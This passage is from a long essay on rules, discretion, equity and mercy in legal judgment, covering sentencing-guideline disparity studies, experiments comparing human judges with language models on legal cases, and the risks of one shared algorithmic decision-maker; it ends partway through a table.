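American federal sentencing is a good test of what rules achieve, because Congress replaced broad discretion with something close to a rule, which the Supreme Court later loosened. Until the late 1980s federal judges could choose almost any sentence below a high maximum. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, sponsored by the liberal senator Edward Kennedy and the conservative senator Strom Thurmond, created a commission to write binding guidelines.

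The guidelines took effect in November 1987. Their core is a grid with 258 boxes. One side of the grid measures the seriousness of the crime, the other measures the offender's record, and the box where they meet gives a range of sentences. The top of the range is about 25 percent above the bottom, so a box that starts at 100 months ends at 125. Judges could go outside the range only in narrow circumstances, for instance when a prosecutor agreed that the defendant had helped prosecute others.

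*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) used courts that assigned cases at random to estimate the gap between two typical judges' average sentences. Under the guidelines, the gap fell by about a third as a share of the average sentence, from 17 to 11 percent, but by only a fifth in months, from 4.9 to 3.9, because sentences had become longer. The average sentence implied by these figures rose from about 29 months to about 35.

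The estimate covers the sentences judges announced. Parole had already narrowed the differences in time served before the guidelines, so the real improvement may have been smaller.

Sentences can become more uniform without becoming better. Anderson and colleagues use "disparity" only for differences that depend on who makes the decision, and they give the punishment of cocaine offences as an example of what this definition leaves out. Under a 1986 law, five grams of crack carried the same minimum sentence as 500 grams of powder cocaine. If every judge applied that ratio, there would be no disparity in this sense, even if the ratio was unjust.

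Some people who had asked for uniformity came to regret it. In 1987 Stephen Trott, then a senior official in the Justice Department, urged the commission to leave judges little discretion. By 1994 he was a judge, and he wrote to the commission's new chairman that "the cure is worse than the disease".

### After Booker

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial and made them advisory. Two decisions in 2007 loosened them further. *Gall* required appeals courts to defer to trial judges who went outside the range, and *Kimbrough* let trial judges reject the commission's policies.

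*Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2013) covers more than 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009. A defendant assigned to a judge one standard deviation harsher than average received 2.6 extra months in prison before *Booker* and 5.3 after *Kimbrough* and *Gall*. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, two judges picked at random differ by about 1.13 standard deviations, so the expected gap between them grew from roughly 3 months to 6. The 6-month gap is larger than the one Anderson and colleagues found before there were any guidelines, although the two studies used different methods and sentences had grown longer in the meantime.

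Yang also summarises an earlier study by Ryan Scott of ten judges in Boston, where the judge's influence on sentence length nearly doubled after *Booker* too. In cases without a mandatory minimum sentence, the court's lenient and harsh judges came to differ by more than two years on average. Some judges still sentenced below the recommended range in about 16 percent of cases, while others now did so in as many as 53 percent.

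Disparity fell when the guidelines became binding and rose when they became advisory. Together, these changes are better evidence that the guidelines constrained judges than either would be alone, but they do not show which sentences were right. *Kimbrough* concerned a crack dealer's sentence and the commission's ratio between crack and powder cocaine. A judge who considered that ratio indefensible and stopped following it may have made fewer mistakes, even though her sentences then differed more from those of a colleague who kept to it.

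In a 2010 survey of federal trial judges, 75 percent said the advisory guidelines best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3 percent preferred the mandatory ones. Judges have an interest in keeping their own discretion, but they also see the defendants.

### Where the discretion went

Critics complain that the guidelines moved discretion from judges to prosecutors. The more a sentence depends on a few recorded facts, the more power passes to whoever decides which facts to record. Anderson and colleagues give the example of one prosecutor charging a man in a way that brings a mandatory minimum of ten years, while another would charge him in a way that brings five. Even if judges apply the law uniformly to each charge, the man's punishment will depend on which prosecutor handles his case.

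Nobody knows how much of the old disparity moved in this way. Anderson and colleagues did not try to measure differences between prosecutors, because that is very difficult. Yang found that prosecutors' use of mandatory minimums was a prominent source of disparity in the later period. Prosecutors make these choices in private, while judges pass sentence in open court, so a rule that binds only judges can make unequal treatment harder to see.

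### One appeal, three kinds of judge

The sentencing guidelines made judges follow rules more closely than many of them wanted to. Language models seem to follow rules closely without such pressure. The evidence for this comes mainly from experiments first run on human judges.

In one experiment, federal judges spent 55 minutes on an appeal in a real war crimes case from an international tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, varied whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant to the appeal. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more.

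The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges discussed the precedent in their written reasons and did not mention what kind of person the defendant was. The sample was small, with 32 judges (31 according to later papers). But *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021) reports a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries that also found no effect of precedent.

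By contrast, 91 students from elite American law schools who decided the war crimes appeal followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, according to *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024).

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the same materials and compared its decisions with those of the 31 judges. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, so it resembled the students. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a post about the paper that the language model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, describes how they then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

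### Kansas or Nebraska?

Posner and Saran's later experiment compares a rule with a standard. It uses a case that Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, had given to 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes each. A car accident happens in Kansas or Nebraska, and the people involved both live in the other state. The court has to decide which state's law governs the claim, which affects how much the injured person can recover.

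Half the judges sat in an imaginary court in Wyoming, whose rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, which uses a standard instead and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Here that standard points towards the state where both parties live. The experiment also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, which makes eight versions of the case.

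Sympathy made no detectable difference this time, and the law made surprisingly little. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. In *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klerman (2023) note with some surprise that judges in South Dakota tended to apply the old rule about the place of the accident. Their 2021 working paper reports that many judges also awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap.

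Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-5, which reached the legally correct result in every version, under both the rule and the standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did the same. Human judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

A perfect score on one case is a narrow result. The question has a textbook answer, and federal judges often leave such questions to their clerks. Klerman and Spamann published their study before the models were trained, so the models may have read about it. Even so, the result is the clearest evidence yet for premise 3 of the argument for the machine, since the model reached the same verdict in versions of the case that differed only in how sympathetic the parties were, while the judges often disagreed with one another on every version.

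### Following the law and judging well

Posner and Saran argue that human judges can depart from rules when following them would produce bad results, and that this apparent weakness is a strength. They do not conclude that GPT-4o is a better judge. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote their argument.

This argument assumes what it needs to prove, that the judges' departures from the law were wise. In the war crimes case they may not have been. The judges seem to have responded to whether they liked the defendant, and they did not admit this in their written reasons. If his character really was irrelevant, they gave like cases different verdicts, which is the fault described in premise 2. Even if a person's character matters to justice where the law ignores it, a judge who relies on it ought to be willing to say so in writing.

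The experiments cannot show that the models judged better either, because success is defined as following the law. A model that applied the old ratio exactly when sentencing crack dealers would have scored perfectly. Posner and Saran define an error as any departure from the law, but they acknowledge that under a standard a judge may just be using the discretion it allows. If lawmakers chose "most significant relationship" because they wanted judges to weigh the circumstances, a model that always returns the textbook answer turns their standard into a rule.

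Judge Norton describes how she follows the law without giving up her own judgment. When the law compels a result she thinks is bad, she follows it, but she may add a footnote saying that she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers early that they may not like how the case will end and suggests that they settle. A model that always applied the law would need to do something similar, or lawmakers would lose one way of learning that a rule is working badly.

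How a model handles conflicts between law and justice depends partly on its instructions. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and ignored the legal rules when told to decide by justice, whereas people weighed the two against each other. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them a little less rigid. This had not worked with GPT-4o in the war crimes case.

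Katz and Zamir also found far less noise in the models' decisions than in people's. But if one sentence in the prompt shifts a model from applying the law to favoring the just outcome, whoever writes that sentence settles thousands of cases at once. The author of the prompt would then hold the power that the sentencing guidelines gave to prosecutors.

Another study seems to show a more direct advantage. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers suggest that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately, though they concede that nobody knows the correct sentence. Measuring distance from the average also favours steadiness almost automatically. In the court where half the judges give 6 months and half give 18, a model that gives anything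 between 7 and 17 will be closer to the average than any of them. If all the judges are too severe, a model that stays close to their average will be too.

### A directive for every case

Because rules are crude and standards are applied inconsistently, some lawyers hope that computers will make both unnecessary. The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted this in 2017. Lawmakers would state a goal, such as preventing accidents without slowing traffic too much, and a machine would use predictions to turn it into a precise instruction for each situation, which Casey and Niblett called a microdirective. A driver's dashboard might show 38 miles an hour in fog at dusk and 57 on an empty road at dawn.

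Such a system would have the precision of a standard and the clarity of a rule. In the example of the 1,000 drivers, it would take the fog into account as the officials do, but without their random misjudgments. If its scores were off by 2 points on average, it would make 20 mistakes, compared with 80 for the speed limit. Drivers could also learn from it what to do before they set out, which they cannot do with a standard. Kaplow's objection to detailed rules for rare situations would be much weaker, since writing another rule would take almost no work.

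The critics' best argument is that the system would need a goal it could calculate with. H. L. A. Hart thought that lawmakers who try to regulate the future have two handicaps, which Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, quotes as "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". Better predictions reduce the ignorance of fact, but a council would still have to decide how many minutes of drivers' time are worth one broken leg. Under a standard, courts can leave that question open until a case forces them to answer part of it. The system would need some answer before it could display its first number.

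A vague standard often acquires a specific meaning without anyone voting on it. *The Reasonableness Machine* (Sheppard, 2021) shows how this could happen with the American negligence test, which asks whether the defendant took the care that a reasonably prudent person would take. On one reading, reasonable care is whatever most people do. On another, named after the judge Learned Hand, it means taking any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. Others read the test as an appeal to social conventions or to morality.

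Suppose a $100 handrail would prevent a 1 percent chance of a $20,000 injury. The expected harm is $200, more than the handrail costs, so a landlord who leaves it out is negligent by Hand's test. If most landlords leave it out, he is not negligent by the test of average conduct. A machine could apply either test with complete consistency. Sheppard expects that people who want to automate the law will be drawn to the tests that are easiest to compute, such as average conduct, even though these are not the mainstream ones. Better technology may later make the others practical to compute, but by then courts may have grown used to the easier test.

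*Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou 2026) extends this objection to a related programme, the "legal singularity" of Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie. Markou argues that the programme moves discretion "into the politics of measurement", and that it should be refused even if it works, because what it would deliver "is no longer law". A supporter can reply that judges and prosecutors also measure things, usually without saying how, and that a published formula is easier to challenge than a prosecutor's hunch. This reply is fair where the formula is public and somebody has the power to change it, but weaker where a company keeps the formula secret or where it contains too many terms for anyone to follow.

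Microdirectives also make it harder for people to tell whether the law has treated them equally. Two neighbours who drive the same road under a uniform speed limit can see that it applies to both. If their dashboards show personal limits of 48 and 55, each has to trust that the difference reflects something relevant, such as a worn tyre, rather than, say, an address.

In an American negligence trial, jurors decide what a reasonable person would have done, and Sheppard values this as a form of democratic participation and deliberation. A machine would take that decision away from them, even if it applied the test more consistently than any jury.

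## Equity, mercy and individualized justice

Suppose the city stops weighing tenants' excuses and adopts a flat rule that anyone who misses the renewal deadline loses two months of housing benefit. Ana missed it because she was sitting with her dying father, and she loses the money like everyone else. A machine could apply this rule perfectly, but many people would say that an official ought to make an exception for her. Aristotle gives the classic defence of that view in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

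### The lead ruler

Aristotle points out that every law is general, and that on some matters no general statement is correct. On those matters, lawmakers write down what holds in most cases, knowing it will be wrong in a few. He does not blame them, because human affairs are irregular. He says a judge should decide a case the lawmaker overlooked as the lawmaker would have if he had been there and known about it. Aristotle calls this equity, and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit each stone.

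People praise the equitable decision as better than the just one, which puzzled Aristotle because it is hard to see how a decision that differs from the just one can be good. He answered that equity is better than legal justice, meaning the result of applying the law's general wording, but no better than justice itself.

An official who paid Ana could say that the council would never have cut off her benefit if it had thought of deathbeds. He would be treating her differently from most tenants who missed the deadline, but only because her case is unlike theirs. He would also have to pay Ben, whose excuse is the same. Equity is therefore compatible with premise 1, that like cases should get the same verdict, because it only changes which cases count as alike.

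Equity can still create noise, because officials have to guess what the council would have decided, and two officials may guess differently about a tenant who sat with a dying neighbour. The council could write the exceptions down, but Aristotle, like the particularists, doubted that anyone could foresee them all.

In principle, equity could also count against people, since a general law can be too lenient as well as too harsh. Tasioulas (2003), in *Mercy*, notes that Scotland's high court long claimed the power to punish obviously criminal acts that no law covered, and arguably used it in 1989 to make rape within marriage a crime. But judges mostly use equity to reduce punishments. Nussbaum (1993), in *Equity and Mercy*, attributes this to the difficulty of living well. She argues that a judge who looks closely at an offender's life, as a reader follows a character in a novel, will more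 often find obstacles that lessen the blame than facts that increase it. She contrasts this with an older Greek idea of justice, also noted by William Ransome, in which punishment restores a balance by matching the severity of the wrong.

Tasioulas replies that Nussbaum describes only a tendency, whereas people think there is always some reason against punishing an offender more than the law provides. He traces that reason to the principle that the state should announce its punishments in advance. A judge can impose less than the announced penalty, but not more, without breaking the state's promise to the offender.

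### The dilemma of mercy

An equitable judge corrects a law that would punish someone more than he deserves, whereas a merciful judge punishes someone less than he deserves. For centuries English kings used the "prerogative of mercy" to spare people who had killed by accident, because the law of murder did not distinguish them from deliberate killers. Despite the name, these pardons were acts of equity, since those people did not deserve to hang.

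The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy described the difficulty with real mercy in 1988. Suppose a robber's crime calls for six years in prison, but the judge gives him four because he had a brutal childhood. If the childhood made him less to blame, he deserved four years, and the judge was just rather than merciful. If it did not, the judge acted unjustly, which is a vice. The next robber, who gets the full six years, could also ask why he was not shown the same mercy.

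Tasioulas rejects the first half of the dilemma because it assumes that every morally relevant fact is a matter of justice. He thinks that justice in punishment depends on how bad the crime was, which in turn depends on the harm done and how far the offender was to blame for it. Facts about the offender's life can matter in another way, because they can make a deserved punishment excessively hard on him. Tasioulas lists four kinds:

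- a deprived or violent upbringing;
- unusually hard circumstances at the time of the crime;
- a grave misfortune that the punishment would make worse;
- sincere repentance.

His example of the third is a father who broke a law requiring smoke detectors and then lost his whole family in a fire. The father is as guilty as anyone else who broke that law. But Tasioulas favours a theory on which the main purpose of punishment is to communicate society's condemnation to the wrongdoer, and this man is already consumed by remorse. Imposing the full penalty would be cruel.

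This also answers the second half of the dilemma. When justice and mercy conflict, the just sentence is partly cruel and the merciful one is partly unjust. The judge has to weigh justice against mercy, so the fact that a sentence is unjust does not settle whether she should give it.

Some philosophers try to avoid the conflict by saying that justice permits a range of sentences, such as the three to nine months that the law allowed for Webb's and Hale's thefts, and that the merciful judge picks from the lower end. Tasioulas objects that mercy sometimes requires no punishment at all. The range would then have to run from the maximum down to zero in almost every case, and justice would no longer require anything in particular.

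Tasioulas admits that the boundary between reducing blame and showing mercy is often unclear. In the English case of *Duffy* (1949), a woman killed her violent husband after he had gone to bed. The jury convicted her of murder but recommended mercy, and the conviction was upheld on appeal. She received life imprisonment instead of hanging and was released in less than three years. One person may think the years of violence reduced her guilt, and another that she was fully guilty but deserved compassion. They can still agree on her sentence, and on giving the same sentence to another woman in her position.

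### Two prisoners and one pardon

Suppose Reed and Lang each deserve ten years in prison for burning down a warehouse. After six years, the governor pardons Reed, who is dying, and refuses to pardon Lang, who is healthy. The governor's decisions are consistent because the two men, though they deserve the same punishment, differ in a fact that bears on mercy.

The philosopher Ross Harrison thinks that mercy means sparing one person and not another when nothing distinguishes them, and that the state therefore should not show it. A private lender can forgive one poor debtor and not another because the money is his, but the state owes its citizens reasons because its decisions affect their interests.

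Tasioulas answers that there are reasons for mercy, such as terminal illness, and that the same reason can apply in more than one case. He adds that a judge has a duty to impose the just punishment, and that only another duty could justify departing from it. So if the governor was right to pardon Reed, she normally had a duty to pardon Lang as well. But Lang has a right only to present his case, not to receive mercy, because officials who show mercy often have to gamble that the prisoner's remorse is real or that his account of his childhood is true.

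There may sometimes be no common scale for weighing justice against mercy, so that the governor could reasonably pardon a dying arsonist or refuse. Tasioulas considers telling Lang, who was refused a pardon, that he too had a chance of one and is no worse off than he would have been in a system without mercy. But he accepts Lang's deeper complaint that his freedom depended on the personality of whoever happened to decide. The state could reduce this dependence with rules for such cases, but then some officials would have to act against their deepest moral convictions. Tasioulas leaves each society to decide which of these is worse.

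Respect for an official's convictions is a reason to let two governors differ, but not to let one governor treat two identical petitions differently, because her convictions are the same both times. She also has no need to choose between the two men, since pardons are not scarce in the way the last place in the addiction programme is. Withdrawing Reed's pardon would make them equal but help nobody, so the better remedy is to pardon Lang. On this view mercy, like equity, adds to the list of relevant features without weakening premise 1. Only someone who thinks of mercy as a gift that the giver may withhold for no reason has to reject the premise.

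### Juries and the death penalty

The U.S. Supreme Court came to require that offenders in death penalty cases be treated both consistently and individually, so American courts have had to work out in detail how to do both. The consistency requirement goes back to *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), which overturned the death sentences of three men, one convicted of murder and two of rape. At the time, juries could choose between death and prison without any guidance. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's article "Furman v. Georgia," some juries imposed death while others gave life sentences to similar defendants convicted of the same crime. Justice Potter Stewart compared receiving a death sentence under this system to being struck by lightning.

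At least 35 states then rewrote their laws. Some made the death penalty mandatory for certain murders, which was the surest way to end arbitrary sentencing. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) the Supreme Court struck down such a law because the sentencer had to consider the character and record of the individual offender. Other states kept some discretion but allowed only listed circumstances to spare a defendant. In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978) the Court rejected Ohio's law of this kind. Sandra Lockett had driven the getaway car for a robbery in which an accomplice killed a pawnbroker, and Ohio's list left out her minor role. The leading opinion held that the sentencer must be free to consider any aspect of a defendant's character, record or crime that the defendant offers as a reason for a lesser sentence.

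In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Walton v. Arizona* (1990), Justice Antonin Scalia argued that no state could satisfy both of the Court's requirements for death sentencing. *Furman* required states to limit a jury's discretion to impose death, while *Woodson* and *Lockett* left them hardly able to limit its discretion to refuse death. Because a jury makes only one choice, between death and prison, he considered these requirements incompatible. A defendant could offer either a deprived or a spoiled childhood as a reason for leniency, and each juror could give it whatever weight he liked. Scalia announced that he would stop enforcing the requirement from *Woodson* and *Lockett*.

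The Court answered that the two requirements apply at different stages. The law first narrows the group of murderers who are eligible for death, and the jury then considers each eligible person individually. As an invented example, suppose that a state convicts 1,000 similar murderers, and that each jury imposes death at random one time in ten. Any two of these murderers would then have an 18 percent chance of getting different sentences. Now suppose that the law limits the death penalty to the worst 100, and that juries sentence half of them to death, again at random. The average chance that a murderer's sentence differs from that of someone in the same group falls from 18 percent to 5, because the other 900 are all spared. But among the 100 who are eligible, that chance rises to about 50 percent.

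Juries do not choose at random, and some of their disagreements reflect real differences between defendants. But Scalia argued that they have no common standard for deciding which differences count. He thought a state should be able to specify which facts matter and have every jury apply the same standard to each defendant. He did not object to individual consideration itself.

Justice Harry Blackmun agreed that the requirements conflict but drew the opposite conclusion. He had voted to uphold the death penalty in *Furman* although he personally disliked it. In *Callins v. Collins* (1994), he alone dissented when the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear a Texas prisoner's appeal. He wrote that each new procedure meant to solve the problem had made it reappear somewhere else, and that the state could not end arbitrary death sentences without giving up individual sentencing, which was just as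 essential. His dissent quoted an earlier ruling that the state must impose death "fairly, and with reasonable consistency, or not at all". He concluded that the state should not impose it at all, and declared that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death". Scalia replied that the Constitution's text permits the death penalty. According to Oxford University Press's teaching edition of the case, he thought the Court had imposed too many safeguards.

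The conflict between consistency and individualized justice is sharper for the death penalty than for most punishments. A court can take a few months off a prison term for a hard childhood, but it cannot partly reduce a death sentence. The conflict also arises partly because each jury consists of twelve new people who usually never decide another such case. A single machine could in principle consider every fact the defence offered and give each the same weight in every trial, but someone would have to choose those weights or accept the ones the machine had learned. In *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), the US Supreme Court ruled that states may not restrict the significance that a jury gives to a defendant's intellectual disability. A state that let a machine decide would be fixing that significance for every defendant.

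### Compassionate judgments without a compassionate judge

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) makes the best-known argument that a machine could judge as well as a human, even when a case calls for compassion. He thinks people should assess judges by their decisions, not by how they reach them. He proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts evaluates the opinions without knowing who wrote them. In his view, a program that does at least as well as the average judge is good enough for the job, though the United States would probably have to amend its Constitution before appointing one.

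The main criterion is whether an opinion persuades the panel that its result is correct; admiration for the argument would not be enough. The panel could also be asked to look for compassion or wisdom. Volokh concedes that a machine may be unable to have these qualities, but says that litigants need compassionate judgments and that a program could win on that criterion too.

The contest as Volokh describes it would be a poor test of consistency. His program would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, then choose the result with the best opinion. If Lang's lawyer wrote a clumsier petition than Reed's, the program's most persuasive opinion might be a moving one in Reed's case and a stern one in Lang's, and a panel that read each separately could find both persuasive. To catch this, the panel would have to read opinions on matched pairs of cases together. Volokh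 suggests a similar test for prejudice, in which the program gets the same facts twice with a witness's race or sex changed.

Equity also requires the program to recognize when a rule gives the wrong result and still follow the rule the rest of the time. Volokh cites Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, who consider it an open question whether a machine can be programmed to do this. He answers that a program that fails the test should not be used as a judge. The experiments by Katz and Zamir are discouraging so far, because their models mostly did not weigh law against justice as people did. But those models were not trained to be judges, and a contest like Volokh's could expose this kind of failure.

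### A hearing before someone who can depart from the rule

Another objection is that a person facing punishment or the loss of her home is owed a hearing before someone who can depart from the rule. Aristotle's account of equity supports part of this. If lawmakers cannot foresee every exception, the person in the exceptional case may be the only one who can point it out. Ana knows why she missed the deadline, and the council does not. A clerk who listens kindly but cannot pay her does not give her what she needs. Tasioulas's right to present a case for mercy also requires a listener with the power to act, since the right would be useless without one.

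So far this is an objection to rigid rules and to formulas that accept only a few fixed facts. A language model could read Ana's whole explanation, and the city could authorise it to make exceptions. Ana would get a better hearing from that model than from the clerk, who has no power to make exceptions.

The objection to machines also depends on the claim that the judge must be human. One reason given is that a judge must share the life of the people she judges. Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, whom Volokh quotes, argue that following a rule means taking part in a human practice, which a machine without a childhood or a social history cannot do. This argument is stronger for mercy. Tasioulas describes merciful people as responding to misfortunes that could have happened to them, and a machine cannot truthfully think "there but for the grace of God go I". But a human judge may never have that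 thought either, and a defendant gains little from a judge who could sympathise with him but doesn't.

Others say that human dignity requires a fellow human to hear a person's claim. Volokh treats this mainly as a question of public acceptance, and notes that people get used to new things. In American polls, for example, approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26 percent in 1969 to 60 percent in 1978. Growing acceptance does not answer the objection, because people can get used to treatment that wrongs them. His stronger point is that slow and expensive courts already deny many people a proper hearing. Someone choosing between a careful machine now and a hurried judge in two years may reasonably choose the machine.

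A more practical version of the objection is that a model with fixed weights does not learn from the cases it hears. A judge whom Ana persuades may see the rule differently from then on, and may tell the council that it needs changing. The model can make an exception for Ana and then decide the next case with no information about hers. The city can partly remedy this by collecting the exceptions and having officials review them, but those officials need the power to change the rule, or at least to overrule the model.

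### Mercy by policy

If a state programmed a machine to release every prisoner whom two doctors expected to die within six months, some people would say that the released prisoners had not received mercy, because nobody had decided to spare them. Claudia Card, a philosopher whom Tasioulas discusses, thought it hard to recognise an act as mercy if the person had to do it anyway. In *Bernard*, an English appeal court likewise said that a judge may reduce a sick offender's sentence as an act of mercy in exceptional circumstances, "rather than by virtue of a general principle".

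Tasioulas allows for duties of mercy and for legal rules about it, so on his view a fixed policy can be merciful if its leniency comes from concern for the prisoner. Legislators showed mercy if they adopted the policy out of compassion for dying prisoners, and the machine carried it out. They did not show mercy if they adopted it to save on hospital bills, even though each prisoner would have gone home on the same day either way.

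Once a policy of releasing dying prisoners is law, a prisoner who qualifies is entitled to release, and refusing him would wrong him in a way that an ordinary denial of mercy might not. In that sense the policy turns mercy into something closer to justice. Any room left for mercy would be in cases the policy does not cover, such as a prisoner with eight months to live or one whose child is dying.

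Leaving some releases to chance would not restore mercy. If a machine freed one dying prisoner in ten by random sampling, its decisions would be less predictable than the policy but no more merciful, and the other nine prisoners could make the same complaint as Lang.

Fixed policies also suit some grounds for mercy better than others. Doctors can usually confirm a terminal illness, but remorse is easier to fake, and Tasioulas quotes Montaigne's remark that nothing is easier to counterfeit than devotion. If a machine always gave a shorter sentence for certain signs of remorse, lawyers would soon learn those signs and coach their clients to show them. Sincere and insincere offenders would then get the same reduction, and only those who were badly advised or too honest to pretend would not get it.

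## One judge for everyone and the errors it repeats

A machine that shortens sentences for the wrong signs of remorse will do so in every court that uses it. A human judge who mistakes tears for remorse does so only in her own courtroom, and her colleagues may make different mistakes.

Suppose a country has 100 asylum judges, each of whom wrongly refuses one deserving applicant in ten. If 10,000 deserving people apply, the judges wrongly refuse 1,000. A machine with the same error rate would also refuse 1,000. But the human judges make mistakes for different reasons. Judge Smith distrusts people who forget dates, and Judge Jones distrusts people who travelled through a safe country. The machine might refuse everyone who forgets dates, whichever office hears the claim and however often the applicant tries again.

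### Nine judges and nine copies

A panel improves on its members only if they make different mistakes. Suppose nine judges answer yes or no, each is right in 70 percent of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least five judges are. The chance that exactly k of the nine are right is C(9, k) · 0.7^k · 0.3^(9−k), where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of nine.

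| Judges who are right | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 17.2% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |

If nine judges are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. Nine copies of one such judge all give the same answer, so their majority is right 70 percent of the time, the same as the judge alone.

The Condorcet jury theorem generalises this. If independent judges are each more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. The effect reverses for judges who are usually wrong. If nine independent judges are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only 27 percent of the time.

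One language model run nine times would match the nine independent judges only if it answered correctly in 70 percent of its runs on every case. But Madur found that models seldom change their verdicts between runs, so repetition would leave most of their mistakes in place.

Human panels fall somewhere between nine independent judges and nine copies, and for verdicts that are numbers a formula covers the whole range. Suppose each judge's sentence misses the right one by a random amount with variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and the misses of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n misses is n variances plus n(n−1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n²:

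variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

Averaging nine judges' sentences cuts the error variance from σ² to 0.11σ² if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but only to 0.64σ² at ρ = 0.6, and not at all if the judges are copies of one another (ρ = 1). In a court where one judge's sentence is typically off by 6 months, the average of nine would typically be off by 2 months if the judges' errors were independent and by 4.8 months at a correlation of 0.6.

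Adding more judges hardly helps. With a hundred, the typical miss is 4.66 months, and no number of judges can bring it below 4.65. We can split each judge's miss into a part that all the judges share, with variance ρσ², and a part of her own, with variance (1−ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks the judges' own parts because some are too high and others too low. It leaves the shared part unchanged, so the variance cannot fall below ρσ². On any one case, the shared part behaves like the bias in the error formula. At ρ = 0.6, nine judges are equivalent to about 1.55 independent ones, and an unlimited number to 1.67.

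### Refused every time

Appeals rely on the same principle as panels. If the 1,000 asylum seekers whom the human judges wrongly refused could appeal to an independent judge with the same error rate, about 100 would lose again, and a further appeal would leave about 10. If a copy of the machine heard the appeals, all 1,000 would still lose. Human appeals correct fewer errors than this calculation suggests, because the judges have the same legal training and read the same file.

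Repeated chances also help people with bad claims. If each independent judge wrongly grants one undeserving claim in ten, an undeserving applicant who may try three judges will succeed 27 percent of the time. A panel of three deciding by majority vote would be wrong in only about 3 percent of cases, whether or not the claim is deserving.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use the term "systemic failure" for a person whom every decision-maker fails. They measure how much failures fall on the same people by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated. If three independent asylum judges each fail one applicant in ten, the expected rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Three copies of the machine all fail the same one in ten, so the ratio is 100.

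Their experiments tested whether programs that share components have higher ratios. Sharing training data reliably raised the ratio. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results that depended on the method of adaptation. So using different programs in different courts may not protect anyone if the programs learned from the same records.

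Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, call a decision arbitrary if it does not serve the decision-maker's own aims, as when an employer interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They argue that a single employer who does this wrongs nobody, even if it treats two equally good applicants differently, because employers have no duty to applicants to pursue their own profit efficiently.

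Hiring programs often learn accidental patterns. For example, if the few graduates of one college in the training data happened to be bad employees, a program may reject every graduate of that college. This would be a nuisance to those graduates if one employer used the program, but it would shut them out of a career if a whole industry did. Creel and Hellman argue that the wrong lies in excluding people from an important part of life without a good justification, which an accidental pattern cannot provide. *Algorithmic Pluralism*, a related paper, treats such programs as bottlenecks that can cut people off from many paths in life at once.

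They tolerate isolated arbitrary decisions, but not in criminal justice, where the stakes create duties of accuracy. A defendant whom one judge jails on a whim already has a complaint. If all judges used the same program, the defendant could also complain that no other judge would have decided differently.

### A better judge and a worse result

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a more accurate shared judge need not raise the average quality of decisions. They use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. In their model, two firms hire in random order, each choosing the best remaining candidate on its list.

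An invented example with two firms, one star and two ordinary candidates shows how this works. Each firm's own ranking puts the star first 60 percent of the time, and a program that both firms can buy does so 70 percent of the time. When a ranking doesn't put the star first, the two ordinary candidates are equally likely to take first place, and the star is equally likely to come second or third.

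| | Someone hires the star | A firm with its own ranking gets her | A firm with the program gets her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own rankings | 88% | 44% | – |
| One firm buys the program | 91% | 40.5% | 50.5% |
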